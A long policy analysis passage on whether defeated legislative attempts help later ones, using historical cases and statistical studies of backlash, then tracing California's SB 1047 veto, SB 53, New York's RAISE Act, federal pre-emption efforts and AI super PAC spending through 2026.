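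In *Winning Through Losing* (2011), the law professor Douglas NeJaime nevertheless argues that *Bowers* was a productive defeat because advocates used it to provoke outrage, raise money and recruit. At least 21 state advocacy organisations formed between *Bowers* and *Lawrence*. Advocates also turned to forums that the ruling did not bind, and eleven states got rid of their sodomy laws, eight of them through state courts.

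The count of states is less impressive when compared with the earlier trend. Every state had such a law until 1961, and 24 still did in 1986, so 26 states had dropped theirs in 25 years. Eleven more did so in the 17 years after *Bowers*. Among states that still had a law, the share dropping it each year rose from about 2.9% to about 3.5%. That difference is too small to show whether the defeat helped, especially since the AIDS epidemic and a large change in public attitudes fell in the same period. But it suggests that *Bowers* didn't stop the trend in the states, even while it blocked federal claims.

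*Kelo v. City of New London* (2005) produced a much faster reaction. The Supreme Court allowed a Connecticut city to take people's homes for a private redevelopment. Within five years, 43 states had changed their laws to restrict such takings. In *The Upside of Losing* (2013), the legal scholar Ben Depoorter draws on this case to argue more generally that a court defeat can mobilise people better than a victory, because it attaches an abstract rule to a person they can sympathise with. A judge who says the law leaves no choice also directs the public's anger at the legislators who can change it.

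The Institute for Justice, the libertarian law firm behind the case, hoped to win but knew it could use a loss in its political campaign. Depoorter thinks its choice of client mattered because the public sympathised more with Susette Kelo than with the internet archivist who unsuccessfully challenged longer copyright terms. He sensibly counts a defeat as helpful only if the cause ends up better off than if nobody had sued, even after subtracting the harm done by the precedent.

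Whether *Kelo* passes that test is disputed. Depoorter cites the legal scholar Ilya Somin, who found many of the new state laws largely symbolic. A city in Texas moved to seize waterfront businesses within hours of the ruling. Depoorter adds that a poorly argued case that provokes no public reaction can be worse than useless, because the Supreme Court may be less willing to hear the same question again.

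His mechanism works poorly for early legislation because the failure of a bill against a future danger leaves no visible victim. Everyone could see that Susette Kelo stood to lose her house, but when such a bill fails, companies simply carry on as before. A later accident might produce a victim, but people would then be reacting to the accident rather than to the bill's failure.

### The Equal Rights Amendment

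In 1972 Congress sent the states a constitutional amendment guaranteeing equal rights regardless of sex. Thirty states ratified it by the end of 1973, but only five more did so before the extended deadline of June 1982, leaving it three states short. Phyllis Schlafly's campaign against the amendment, begun in 1972, grew into a lasting conservative organisation. Leicht fears something similar will happen with the opponents of AI safety bills.

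ERAmerica, an alliance of women's groups, unions and churches, formed in 1976 solely to win ratification of the Equal Rights Amendment, and it closed in 1982 after the deadline passed. The National Organization for Women survived but lost many of the members it had gained during the campaign. The House voted on the same text again in November 1983, but it fell six votes short of the required two-thirds.

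After the deadline for ratifying the Equal Rights Amendment passed in 1982, no state ratified it until Nevada in 2017. Illinois and Virginia followed, bringing the total to the required 38, but federal archivists refused to certify the amendment because the deadline had passed. By then, supporters had made gains through state equal rights clauses and Supreme Court rulings that struck down many laws treating men and women differently. These gains improved women's lives but also gave people less reason to rebuild the campaign, so the defeat does not fully explain the long silence after 1982.

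### What separates the recoveries from the rest

| Defeat | Binding rule against another try? | Did the organisation survive? | Did the next attempt differ? | Was opinion moving its way? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffrage, New York, 1915 | No | Yes | No | Probably | Won in 1917 |
| Cannabis, California, 2010 | No | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Won in 2016 |
| Carbon price, Washington, 2018 | No | Partly | Yes | Unclear | Law in 2021 |
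| *Kelo*, 2005 | In federal court only | Yes | Yes, in the states | Most people already agreed | 43 states acted by 2010 |
| *Bowers*, 1986 | In federal court only | Yes, and grew | Yes, in the states | Not at first | Overturned in 2003 |
| Equal Rights Amendment, 1982 | Yes, a missed deadline | Main coalition closed | No | Not where it needed votes | Still not in force |

The campaigns differed most clearly in whether the rules let campaigners try again. Where they could, they succeeded within six years. Where a ruling closed one route, they needed another that was still open, and it took 17 years to overturn *Bowers* and reopen the route it had closed. NeJaime recognized this limit in 2011, when he warned that a federal loss on same-sex marriage might be harder for advocates to turn to their advantage than *Bowers*, because many states had by then banned same-sex marriage in their constitutions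 and advocates would have to win over voters directly.

A vetoed or defeated AI bill is one of the easier failures to recover from, since a legislator can introduce it again the next year. A court ruling that states may not regulate AI models, or a federal law that forbids them to, would be much harder to recover from. Advocates therefore risk more by bringing a weak test case or provoking a federal ban on state regulation than by losing a vote.

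An organisation's survival matters because a lesson is useful only if somebody remembers it at the next attempt. New York's suffragists could start again in days because their district captains were still there. Revising the proposal seems to matter less than campaigners assume. It probably helped in California and Washington, but New York's amendment passed unchanged.

Public opinion is the hardest condition to judge, because the campaign itself may have changed it. Cannabis legalisation gives some idea of how much opinion can explain. Between 2000 and 2016, voters in seven states rejected legalisation at least once, and all seven have since adopted it by popular vote. Their campaigns varied greatly in money and skill, so a common cause such as rising national support explains the later wins better than the idea that all seven campaigns managed their defeats well.

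Even this list overstates how often early defeats lead to later wins, because people seldom study movements that vanished. Groups that close leave few records, while groups that eventually win can describe their defeats as preparation. Choosing a late starting date also makes the wait for victory look shorter. Californians first voted on legal cannabis in 1972, when 66% rejected it, and the question did not return to the ballot until 2010. The wait for victory was 44 years from that first vote, rather than six from the 2010 defeat. North Dakota's voters rejected legalisation in 2018, 2022 and 2024, and nobody can yet say whether those campaigns were building towards a win.

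## Statistical studies of narrow defeats and public backlash

Suppose voters in one town reject a new park by 50.2% to 49.8%, and voters in another approve one by the same margin. The towns are probably much alike, and rain on polling day could have reversed either result. If researchers collect hundreds of such votes, the chance differences between towns roughly cancel out, so any large difference years later between the towns that approved parks and those that rejected them is probably due to the results of the votes.

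Economists call this method regression discontinuity. They fit one curve to outcomes after proposals lost and another to outcomes after proposals won, then measure the gap between the curves at the vote share needed to pass. This largely solves the selection problem, because proposals close to that threshold faced about equally strong opposition. A complete list of votes also includes the campaigns that gave up after losing, which histories tend to omit.

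### Towns that vote again

Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, used the method on 1,640 local referendums about buying or protecting open land, held in 1,031 American municipalities between 1988 and 2012. Municipalities where a referendum narrowly passed had similar incomes and education levels to those where one narrowly failed, and there was no sign that anyone had manipulated close results to make them pass.

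In the five years after a narrow defeat, a municipality held on average 0.47 more referendums on land, and passed 0.28 more, than it would have after a narrow win. Second attempts succeeded about half the time. Defeat did not prevent further attempts, but the municipalities that lost at first never caught up with those that had narrowly won in the money they approved for conservation.

Gill and colleagues also checked whether campaigners redesigned their proposals after losing. Municipalities that had lost cut the amount they asked for by about 40% relative to those that had won, but this difference faded among close results. Voters seemed to like the changes that campaigners did make.

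A town that has just voted to buy land has less reason to hold another vote, so towns that narrowly lost can easily outdo towns that narrowly won. Land purchases also seldom face the kind of permanent, well-funded opposition that a law on AI companies would.

### A century of close referendums

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff studied more than 800 state policies that were put to close referendums since 1900, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023). All the votes fell within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing, and he checked whether each policy, or some version of it, was in force in later years.

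Passing a referendum raised a policy's chance of being in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80% of the narrow winners were in force, compared with just under 40% of the narrow losers. Many of the losers passed within a few years or decades of their defeat, but few did after that.

Freitas-Groff argues that voters' decisions tend to last because interest in a policy peaks around the vote and then fades. He found no evidence that people changed their minds about a policy because it had passed. Results were less persistent when a measure affected many people directly or had received a lot of press coverage beforehand. AI policy is attracting more attention every year, so both defeats and victories should be easier to reverse than the average result in his data.

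Repeat votes complicate these comparisons. If a state narrowly rejects a policy and adopts it four years later, the gap between winners and losers shrinks, even though the first win mattered a great deal in the meantime. *Dynamic Regression Discontinuity* (2023) traces the usual method for handling this to a 2010 paper by Cellini, Ferreira and Rothstein. Using that method, Freitas-Groff estimated that winning raises the chance of having the policy later by about 60 percentage points if nobody would otherwise have tried again. The estimate assumes that a win on a later try has the same effect as a win on the first.

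All these figures compare winning with losing, not losing with never having tried. Nobody knows what share of these policies would be in force today if they had never reached the ballot. Freitas-Groff's results are compatible with a share of 30%, which would mean the losing campaigns helped their causes by about ten points, or 50%, which would mean they set them back by about as much.

The results suggest how much damage from a defeat would be tolerable. On his rounded century figures, a campaign with chance p of winning leaves the policy in force with chance 0.8p + 0.4(1 − p), or 0.4 + 0.4p. For an even contest that is 60%, so trying is worthwhile unless defeat lowers the policy's chances by more than 20 points. For a campaign with a 10% chance of winning, the limit is four points, though this applies figures from close votes to a campaign that was never close.

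### Washington State and the other 49

The nearest thing to a comparison between trying a policy and not trying it comes from Washington State's two failed carbon-price initiatives. For *Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?* (2019), Anderson, Marinescu and Shor surveyed about 3,000 Americans on 5 and 6 November 2018, just before the result of the second vote. Respondents across the country read the second initiative's ballot language and said whether they would support it. They also answered 53 questions on other issues, so the researchers could compare people with similar politics.

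Support for the carbon price was 20 percentage points lower in Washington than among similar people elsewhere, with a margin of error of about ten points. On 11 other energy and environmental questions, such as whether to rejoin the Kyoto climate treaty, Washington residents were closer to similar people elsewhere, ranging from about five points less favourable to eight points more favourable. When Anderson and colleagues repeated the comparison for each of the other 49 states, none showed as large a drop in support for the carbon price.

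They attribute the gap to the campaigns and to voters' caution when facing a real decision. The ballot described a "fee", but opponents, who outspent supporters about two to one in 2018, could tell voters it was a tax.

This is the best available evidence that a losing campaign can leave a cause less popular than it would have been without the campaign, but it doesn't show that the harm lasts. The survey polled Washington voters at the end of the second campaign, so the gap could be due mostly to that autumn's advertising and hardly at all to the 2016 defeat. The yes vote also rose slightly between the two initiatives, though their designs differed. The legislature still passed a carbon price in 2021. Another survey a year after the second vote would have shown whether the gap lasted.

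Some of the lost support may have been weak from the start. Conservatives in other states said in the survey that they liked a carbon tax, but most had never heard anyone campaign against one. If Washington's campaigns mainly exposed weak support, the next campaign would have met the same resistance even if the earlier ones had never happened. Polls that show large majorities for AI safety rules could be misleading in the same way.

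### Public opinion after same-sex marriage

Most research on backlash concerns attempts that succeeded. Before the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in 2015, many commentators warned that moving too fast would turn the public against gay people. Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes*, defining backlash as a large, negative and lasting shift in opinion in response to an event that threatens the status quo.

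Bishin and colleagues recruited 2,402 people online and randomly gave each of them one of four invented news stories. In one, a court legalised same-sex marriage in Oregon, and in another the legislature did. The third described a gay pride parade and the fourth, for comparison, was about gun control. People who read about gay rights were no less supportive of same-sex marriage and no colder towards gay people than those who read about gun control. This was also true of evangelical Christians and of people who strongly believed in social hierarchy, the groups the researchers thought most likely to react badly.

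An invented story might be too weak to anger anyone, but the team also surveyed a new sample in the days after the Supreme Court issued two rulings in favour of same-sex marriage on the same day in June 2013. Opinion had barely moved. For *Backlash, Consensus, Legitimacy, or Polarization*, Flores and Barclay interviewed the same people before and after the rulings. They too found no large or lasting negative reaction, according to the Williams Institute's *The Effect of Same-Sex Marriage Policy on Mass Attitudes* (2016).

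A much larger study by Eugene Ofosu, Eric Hehman and colleagues (2019) used about a million responses to an online test of bias, collected over 12 years. Anti-gay bias fell about twice as fast after a state legalised same-sex marriage itself, according to McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S*. But in the 15 states that had not done so by 2015, bias rose immediately after the Supreme Court required them to.

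Hehman suggests that those 15 states had not yet reached the level of support at which most people would accept the ruling. He also warns that cause and effect may run both ways, since states where attitudes were already improving fastest may have been the ones that changed their laws. If his explanation is right, a federal AI law could provoke some resentment in states that would not have passed one themselves.

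### Evidence that laws do provoke backlash

*Laws, Beliefs, and Backlash* (Wheaton, 2022) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Bishin and colleagues. Wheaton studied the equal rights amendments that about half the states added to their own constitutions, mostly in the 1970s. He compared changes in opinion in states that adopted one with changes in states that did not. After adoption, men became much less likely to say that men and women should be equal, while women became slightly more likely to say so. The effect on men did not fade, and it also appeared when he compared counties on either side of a state border.

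Wheaton then found a similar reaction to nearly every major American social law of the past half-century, including the legalisation of same-sex marriage. Liberals reacted the same way to conservative laws. He argues that people care about the values of their children and neighbours, and promote their own values harder when a law moves society away from them.

Part of the disagreement comes from what each study compares. Suppose support for equality rises from 60% to 65% in states that pass a law and from 60% to 70% elsewhere. Surveys before and after the law in the states that passed it would show no backlash, while a comparison between states would show a five-point backlash. Wheaton's approach better fits the question an advocate faces, because it estimates what would have happened without the law. But the choice of comparison doesn't explain why Bishin and colleagues found no backlash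 in an experiment that had its own comparison group. One possible explanation is that a single news story is too little to provoke a backlash. Wheaton's findings on same-sex marriage also conflict directly with Ofosu's, though the people who chose to take Ofosu's online test may not have been typical of their states.

Wheaton reports that the law, rather than the campaign before it, caused the backlash. If that holds for AI, a bill that loses should provoke little public backlash, and advocates should worry more about the reaction to a bill that passes. The Washington result suggests otherwise, because support there was low before any carbon price became law. Energy prices affect every household directly, which may make arguments against a carbon tax unusually effective.

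None of these studies rules out a delayed reaction. Republican support for same-sex marriage peaked at 55% in 2022 and had fallen to 41% by May 2025, according to Gallup figures reported by CNN (2025). A survey taken within days of the ruling could not have detected this fall, although a fall that began seven years later probably has other causes.

Opinion surveys also do not measure the damage Leicht fears most, which is that a defeated bill leaves its opponents organised. Bishin's team later argued in *Elite Mobilization* (2020) that organised elites account for much of what journalists call backlash against gay rights, without any large change in public opinion. A bill could therefore make the next one harder to pass without changing voters' views.

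### When a policy fails in another state

Some early attempts become law and then work badly. *Failures* (Volden 2016) examines how other states react when this happens, using the welfare-to-work policies that states tried between 1997 and 2002, after Congress had given them more freedom to design their own programmes. It compares states in pairs and finds that when both had the same policy and it failed in one, the other became much more likely to abandon it. A policy counted as failing if it did not get welfare recipients into work, shrink the welfare rolls or reduce poverty.

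States paid far less attention to failures in states with very different politics, and conservative states did not abandon policies at a significant rate after those policies failed in liberal states, according to the Batten School's *New Research Confirms States’ Likelihood to Learn From One Another’s Failures*. Legislatures that pay members a full-time salary learned more from other states' failures than those that pay members little.

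This supports Leicht's warning that a badly designed state law could hurt the cause elsewhere. If California passed an AI law that failed, the damage would probably be greatest in other liberal states with full-time legislatures, such as New York, which are also among the most likely to pass such laws. When a policy is bad, though, abandoning it is a benefit, and the states Volden studied were right to do so.

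Legislators may also find it harder to tell whether an AI law has failed. Welfare programmes produce yearly figures on how many people found jobs, but when a disaster doesn't happen, as with the millennium bug, no similar figure shows whether precautions prevented it.

### Comparing places that tried with places that did not

No study has yet compared states where a bill lost with similar states where nobody introduced one, to see which had more success with the next bill. State AI bills since 2023 could supply some of the data. For each state and year, researchers would need to record whether anyone introduced a safety bill, how far it got, who opposed it, and what happened to later bills.

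Comparing narrow defeats with narrow wins would be less useful for legislative votes than for referendums. Legislators often drop bills they expect to lose, so narrow defeats are rare and may differ from narrow wins in other ways. Vetoed bills don't count as narrow defeats, because they had enough votes to pass.

States where someone introduces an AI bill are likely to have been more interested in AI to begin with. Researchers would therefore need cases in which something close to chance decided whether a bill appeared. The Texas legislature normally meets only in odd-numbered years, for example, so a sponsor there could not have introduced a bill in the regular way in 2024, however much she wanted to. Researchers could also compare states where a candidate who promised an AI bill narrowly won with states where one narrowly lost, looking at what each had passed several years later. This would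 measure the overall effect of trying to pass a bill, including the chance that it passes, which is what an advocate most needs to know.

The main obstacle to these studies is the small number of cases. For an attempt with a 30% chance of success now and a 40% chance later, the break-even damage was about 26 points. A study would need about 45 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall that large, and 50 states might supply them over several years. If the chance now is 10%, the break-even damage is 6.7 points, and a study would need about 800 cases in each group to have the same chance of detecting it.

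AI bills alone will not provide that many comparable cases soon, so researchers would have to combine them with bills on other subjects. *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (DellaVigna and Kim, 2025) covers 602 state policies over seven decades, so work on this scale is possible. A study of failed attempts would also need the bills that lost in each state, and it would have to account for the change in how policies spread. From 1950 to 2000, the best predictor of whether a state would adopt a policy was whether nearby states had it. Since 1990, a state's political leaning has also predicted whether it introduces partisan laws, so a defeat in the 1970s may be a poor guide to the effect of one today.

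## AI safety laws since 2023: what followed each defeat

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the best-known AI safety bill to fail so far, on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later, he signed a milder bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. The bills are close enough in subject, sponsors and date that we can judge fairly well how the first failure affected the second attempt.

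### What SB 1047 required

The text that reached Newsom, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered AI models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. It also covered versions of them retrained for more than $10 million. It aimed to prevent "critical harms", including mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks or other crimes by a poorly supervised model that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage.

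Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it from theft, build a way to shut it down completely, and publish a plan for testing and managing its risks. The developer had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. Companies that rent out computing power had to identify any customer buying enough to train a covered model.

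The largest penalties were 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for a repeat violation. A developer that had spent $200 million on that computing power could owe up to $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a repeat. These penalties applied only when a violation had caused injury, property damage or theft, or had put the public in imminent danger.

Wiener's first draft, in February 2024, had been harsher. It would have required developers to determine whether a model had a "positive safety determination", meaning a reasonable belief that it had no hazardous capability and was not close to having one (Foley & Lardner, *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems*). It also included penalties for perjury (Kohler and Klaus, 2024, *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*).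 Later amendments substituted the duty of reasonable care, which courts already apply in negligence cases. Supporters said the amendments had largely addressed open-source developers' concerns. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models replaced an earlier plan for a new state regulator (Engadget, *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*).

Opposition grew while the bill was getting milder. The state Senate had passed it in May by 32 votes to 1, according to California Compute, but nine senators voted against the final version in August. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives the final votes as 49 to 15 in the Assembly and 29 to 9 in the Senate, while an encyclopedia entry, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, gives 48 to 16 and 30 to 9. Kohler and Klaus thought the first draft's perjury penalties and unfamiliar legal language had helped make the bill a target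 for criticism, which would mean that these clauses hurt the bill even after the sponsors had removed them.

### The opponents and the veto

OpenAI, Google, Meta, trade groups and the congresswoman Nancy Pelosi opposed the bill, as did the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which ran the most public campaign against it. They argued that the dangers were speculative and that the bill would drive away investment, hurt open-source software and intrude on national security, which is a federal matter. Elon Musk's company xAI supported the bill, and Anthropic came to support it after legislators adopted some of its suggestions. Supporters replied that most developers had already promised to do much of what the bill required.

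Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave three main reasons for rejecting the bill. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller models might prove just as dangerous. It applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, whether or not the model was used in a high-risk setting. It also wasn't based on evidence about where AI systems were heading. But Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he did not rule out a law that applied only in California.

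Astral Codex Ten, whose account relies on anonymous supporters of the bill, did not believe these reasons. It pointed out that nobody on either side had asked for stricter rules on small models. It suspected that Newsom was repaying Ron Conway, a technology investor who had helped him survive a recall election in 2021 and had apparently lobbied against the bill. The suspicion about Conway is conjecture from the losing side. But the law Newsom signed in 2025 also covers only the largest models, which casts doubt on his first reason.

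### SB 53

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, a hundred days after the veto. At first the bill contained only the least controversial parts of SB 1047: protection for employees who report dangers and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. He added the rules for AI developers in July, a few weeks after an expert group reported to the governor.

Newsom had announced the group on the day of the veto, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Its leaders included Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly criticized SB 1047. Astral Codex Ten noted that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in Li's start-up, and compared the group to O.J. Simpson's promise to find the real killer.

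The experts' report of June 2025 recommended more transparency from developers, a system for reporting incidents and protection for whistleblowers. The law firms Wilson Sonsini (2025) and Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) both trace SB 53 to it. Newsom could now sign a law that followed his own advisers' recommendations, and opponents could hardly call it extreme when Li had helped lead the group behind the report. After the veto, Wiener had complained in a California Senate press release that the governor's office had not offered its criticisms while there was still time to change the bill. With SB 53, he had them in writing before he drafted the main clauses.

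The table compares SB 1047 with the final text, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | Over 10^26 operations, with most duties only for developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Duty of reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Yes | No |
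| Ban on releasing an unreasonably risky model | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Protection for whistleblowers | All employees | Employees who work on serious risks |
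| Checks on customers who rent computing power | Yes | No |
| New state board | Yes | No |
| Plan for CalCompute | Yes | Yes |
| Public report on each new model | No | Yes |

SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state's emergency office regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, according to CalMatters. SB 1047 would have required a yearly statement on critical harms.

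SB 53 kept most of SB 1047's disclosure rules but dropped most of its rules about conduct. A developer must follow the safety plan it publishes, and the state can fine it for breaking that plan, but the developer decides how strict the plan is. The maximum fine is a twentieth of what the developer of a $200 million model could have owed for a first violation under SB 1047. Losing the duty of care matters less than it may seem because, as Kohler and Klaus point out, California's ordinary negligence law already requires AI developers to take reasonable care. People harmed by a model can still sue, but the attorney general lost a specific power to act before anyone was hurt.

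The missing clauses count as an option cost only if California would have passed a stronger law in 2025 had nobody tried in 2024. That seems unlikely, because Newsom would still have been governor, with the same donors and the same industry in his state, and would probably have vetoed a first bill that contained liability and audits. His veto was the obstacle, as the first President Bush's was for family leave. Wiener learned from the 2024 attempt what Newsom would refuse, and the attempt gave Newsom a reason to appoint the experts whose report he later accepted.

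### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, nine months after the veto of SB 1047 and before California had enacted anything. Alex Bores, a former technology worker, was its main sponsor in the state assembly. Like SB 1047, the bill required safety plans, set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The maximum fines were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

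Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments removed the ban on risky releases and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, but they kept the 72-hour deadline and added an oversight office in New York's Department of Financial Services. The law takes effect in January 2027.

Other states can evidently copy a defeated bill. New York's legislators copied SB 1047, but their governor then copied SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it. One interpretation is that SB 1047's defeat led to a weak law that other states won't go beyond. Another is that any governor of a state with a large technology or financial industry would have pushed for something similar. The order of events fits both. If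 a state enacts audit or liability requirements in the next few years, that would be evidence against the first.

### How the forecasts did

One supporter of SB 1047, writing just after the veto, feared there might be no second attempt. The supporter argued that bills that come back year after year usually have a rich and determined interest group behind them, and that AI safety had none. The supporter also expected other states to copy the bill only where the same people and organisations were pushing for it, and worried that the defeat would discredit its approach and leave more room for burdensome, overly specific laws.

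The first fear, that the veto of SB 1047 would end further legislation, proved wrong within a hundred days. Even the president of the California Chamber of Commerce, who opposed the bill, said in the CalChamber statement welcoming the veto that work on new standards would continue the next year. The organisations behind the bill also survived. Its three sponsors were the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice and Economic Security Project Action, a progressive non-profit. According to the legislature's analysis of SB 53, *Artificial intelligence models*, the new bill's sponsors were Encode, a Californian group related to Economic Security Project Action, and a newer organisation, the Secure AI Project.

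The prediction about imitation was mostly wrong, but its exception makes it hard to score because the safety groups active in California also campaigned for RAISE. The third fear was partly right, since neither state has revived the shutdown rule or the compulsory audits. But their replacements were lighter than SB 1047, and the supporter had expected heavier ones.

Some of the bill's supporters had given the industry the same warning, saying it had turned down the best deal it would ever get and that anti-technology socialists would write the next one. The policy writer Dean Ball, who had criticised the bill, advised safety advocates not to ally with such socialists. He suggested splitting SB 1047 into smaller bills on audits, whistleblowers and transparency. SB 53 enacted two of those three, so Ball's forecast was more accurate in California than the supporters' warning. By 2026 that warning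 looked more plausible, because candidates in much of the country were campaigning against data centres.

Leicht's prediction that opponents would be better prepared next time is harder to judge. If the veto had strengthened the opposition in the legislature, SB 53 should have had more trouble there. It passed the Senate 29 to 8, almost the same margin as SB 1047, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. In the Assembly it won 59 votes, about ten more than SB 1047, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models*. Whatever opponents had learned was not enough to stop SB 53, but it was a weaker bill and should have met less resistance, so these votes can't show how a second bill as strong as SB 1047 would have fared.

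Leicht's forecast was much more accurate outside the two legislatures. The technology industry organised on a larger scale than in 2024, both to override state laws and to defeat the people who wrote them.

### Attempts to override state laws

In the United States, a federal law can override, or pre-empt, state laws on the same subject. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Opposition to the idea was less widespread than the vote suggests, since many senators turned against the ban only after negotiations over a weaker version had collapsed.

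President Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. An executive order of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and withheld some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considered onerous. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that a law like Colorado's AI Act would be invalid where it conflicted with federal rules. None of this had become a statute a year after the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can override state law.

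Lawsuits may have helped push Colorado to replace its AI Act, which it passed in 2024 to prevent discrimination when companies use AI for decisions such as hiring and lending. xAI and the Justice Department sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits were probably not the only cause, since Polis had had doubts about the original act since he signed it and the legislature had already postponed it once.

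The leading proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. It would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the areas that SB 53 and RAISE cover or that SB 1047 would have covered. The sponsors' earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, circulated in June and would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In November 2026 Trahan proposed to let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal one, and Democrats will control the House from January. As of early December 2026, SB 53 is in force and RAISE is due to follow, but Congress could still prevent any state from going further.

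A federal ban on stronger state laws would be the most serious option cost in this history, because advocates could no longer try again state by state. Such a ban would be hard to blame on SB 1047's defeat, since a vetoed bill leaves no law to override. The Federal Trade Commission used Colorado's law, which had passed, as its example. This resembles Wheaton's finding that the reaction follows the law rather than the campaign before it.

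### The super PACs

A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the first big AI super PAC, launched in August 2025 with around $100 million. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among its largest donors. The group supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. According to Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026), it also aims to punish legislators who push state rules.

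A rival network, Public First, appeared a few months later to support stronger safeguards. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions more to a related non-profit on condition that the money not be spent on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Advocates of AI safety had nothing comparable in 2024, and they gained it partly because their opponents had organised. Neither side of the argument about early attempts had predicted this.

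The two networks fought hardest over Bores, who ran in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan congressional seat. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge, using federal records, puts the total at $21.3 million. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, in June 2026.

Bores's defeat gives legislators elsewhere little reason to conclude that writing an AI safety law ends a politician's career. He had almost twice as much super PAC money behind him as against him, and Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Legislators could still draw that conclusion, since a misleading example can deter people, as Eric Cantor's primary defeat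 did over immigration.

Leading the Future was more cautious in the general election. It spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats, and had just over $20 million left at the end. The competitive race it spent the most on was for the Senate seat in South Carolina, where it backed the Republican Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Stan puts the AI money behind Graham at $4.8 million, while White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, puts it at nearly $4.1 million.

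The safety side's record was also mixed. Public First spent $600,000 against a Republican congressman in Colorado, who lost. It had also spent $960,000 in a primary to help an Alabama Republican, who then lost to the Democratic incumbent. By White's count, candidates backed by crypto and AI money lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election, but most of that money came from the crypto industry, including more than $64 million in Ohio.

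These results are weak evidence about AI policy, because Democrats did well almost everywhere and won control of Congress. Many Republicans backed by AI money would have lost even without it. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, attributes Democratic victories partly to anger about data centres. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures that day, which is better evidence of their mood because those votes were not about parties. However, someone can oppose a data centre because of electricity prices and have no view on whether AI could help make a pathogen.

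Still, the industry's political money looked less frightening in November than it had in the spring. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Did SB 1047 create this opposition?

The opponents of SB 1047 and the funders of Leading the Future overlap considerably. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI opposed the bill in 2024, and a year later the firm's founders and OpenAI's president were funding the network, which went on to spend more against the sponsor of New York's version than against anyone else. Leicht had predicted something close to this, but he was thinking partly of academics and smaller companies, whereas the money came from some of the richest people in the industry.

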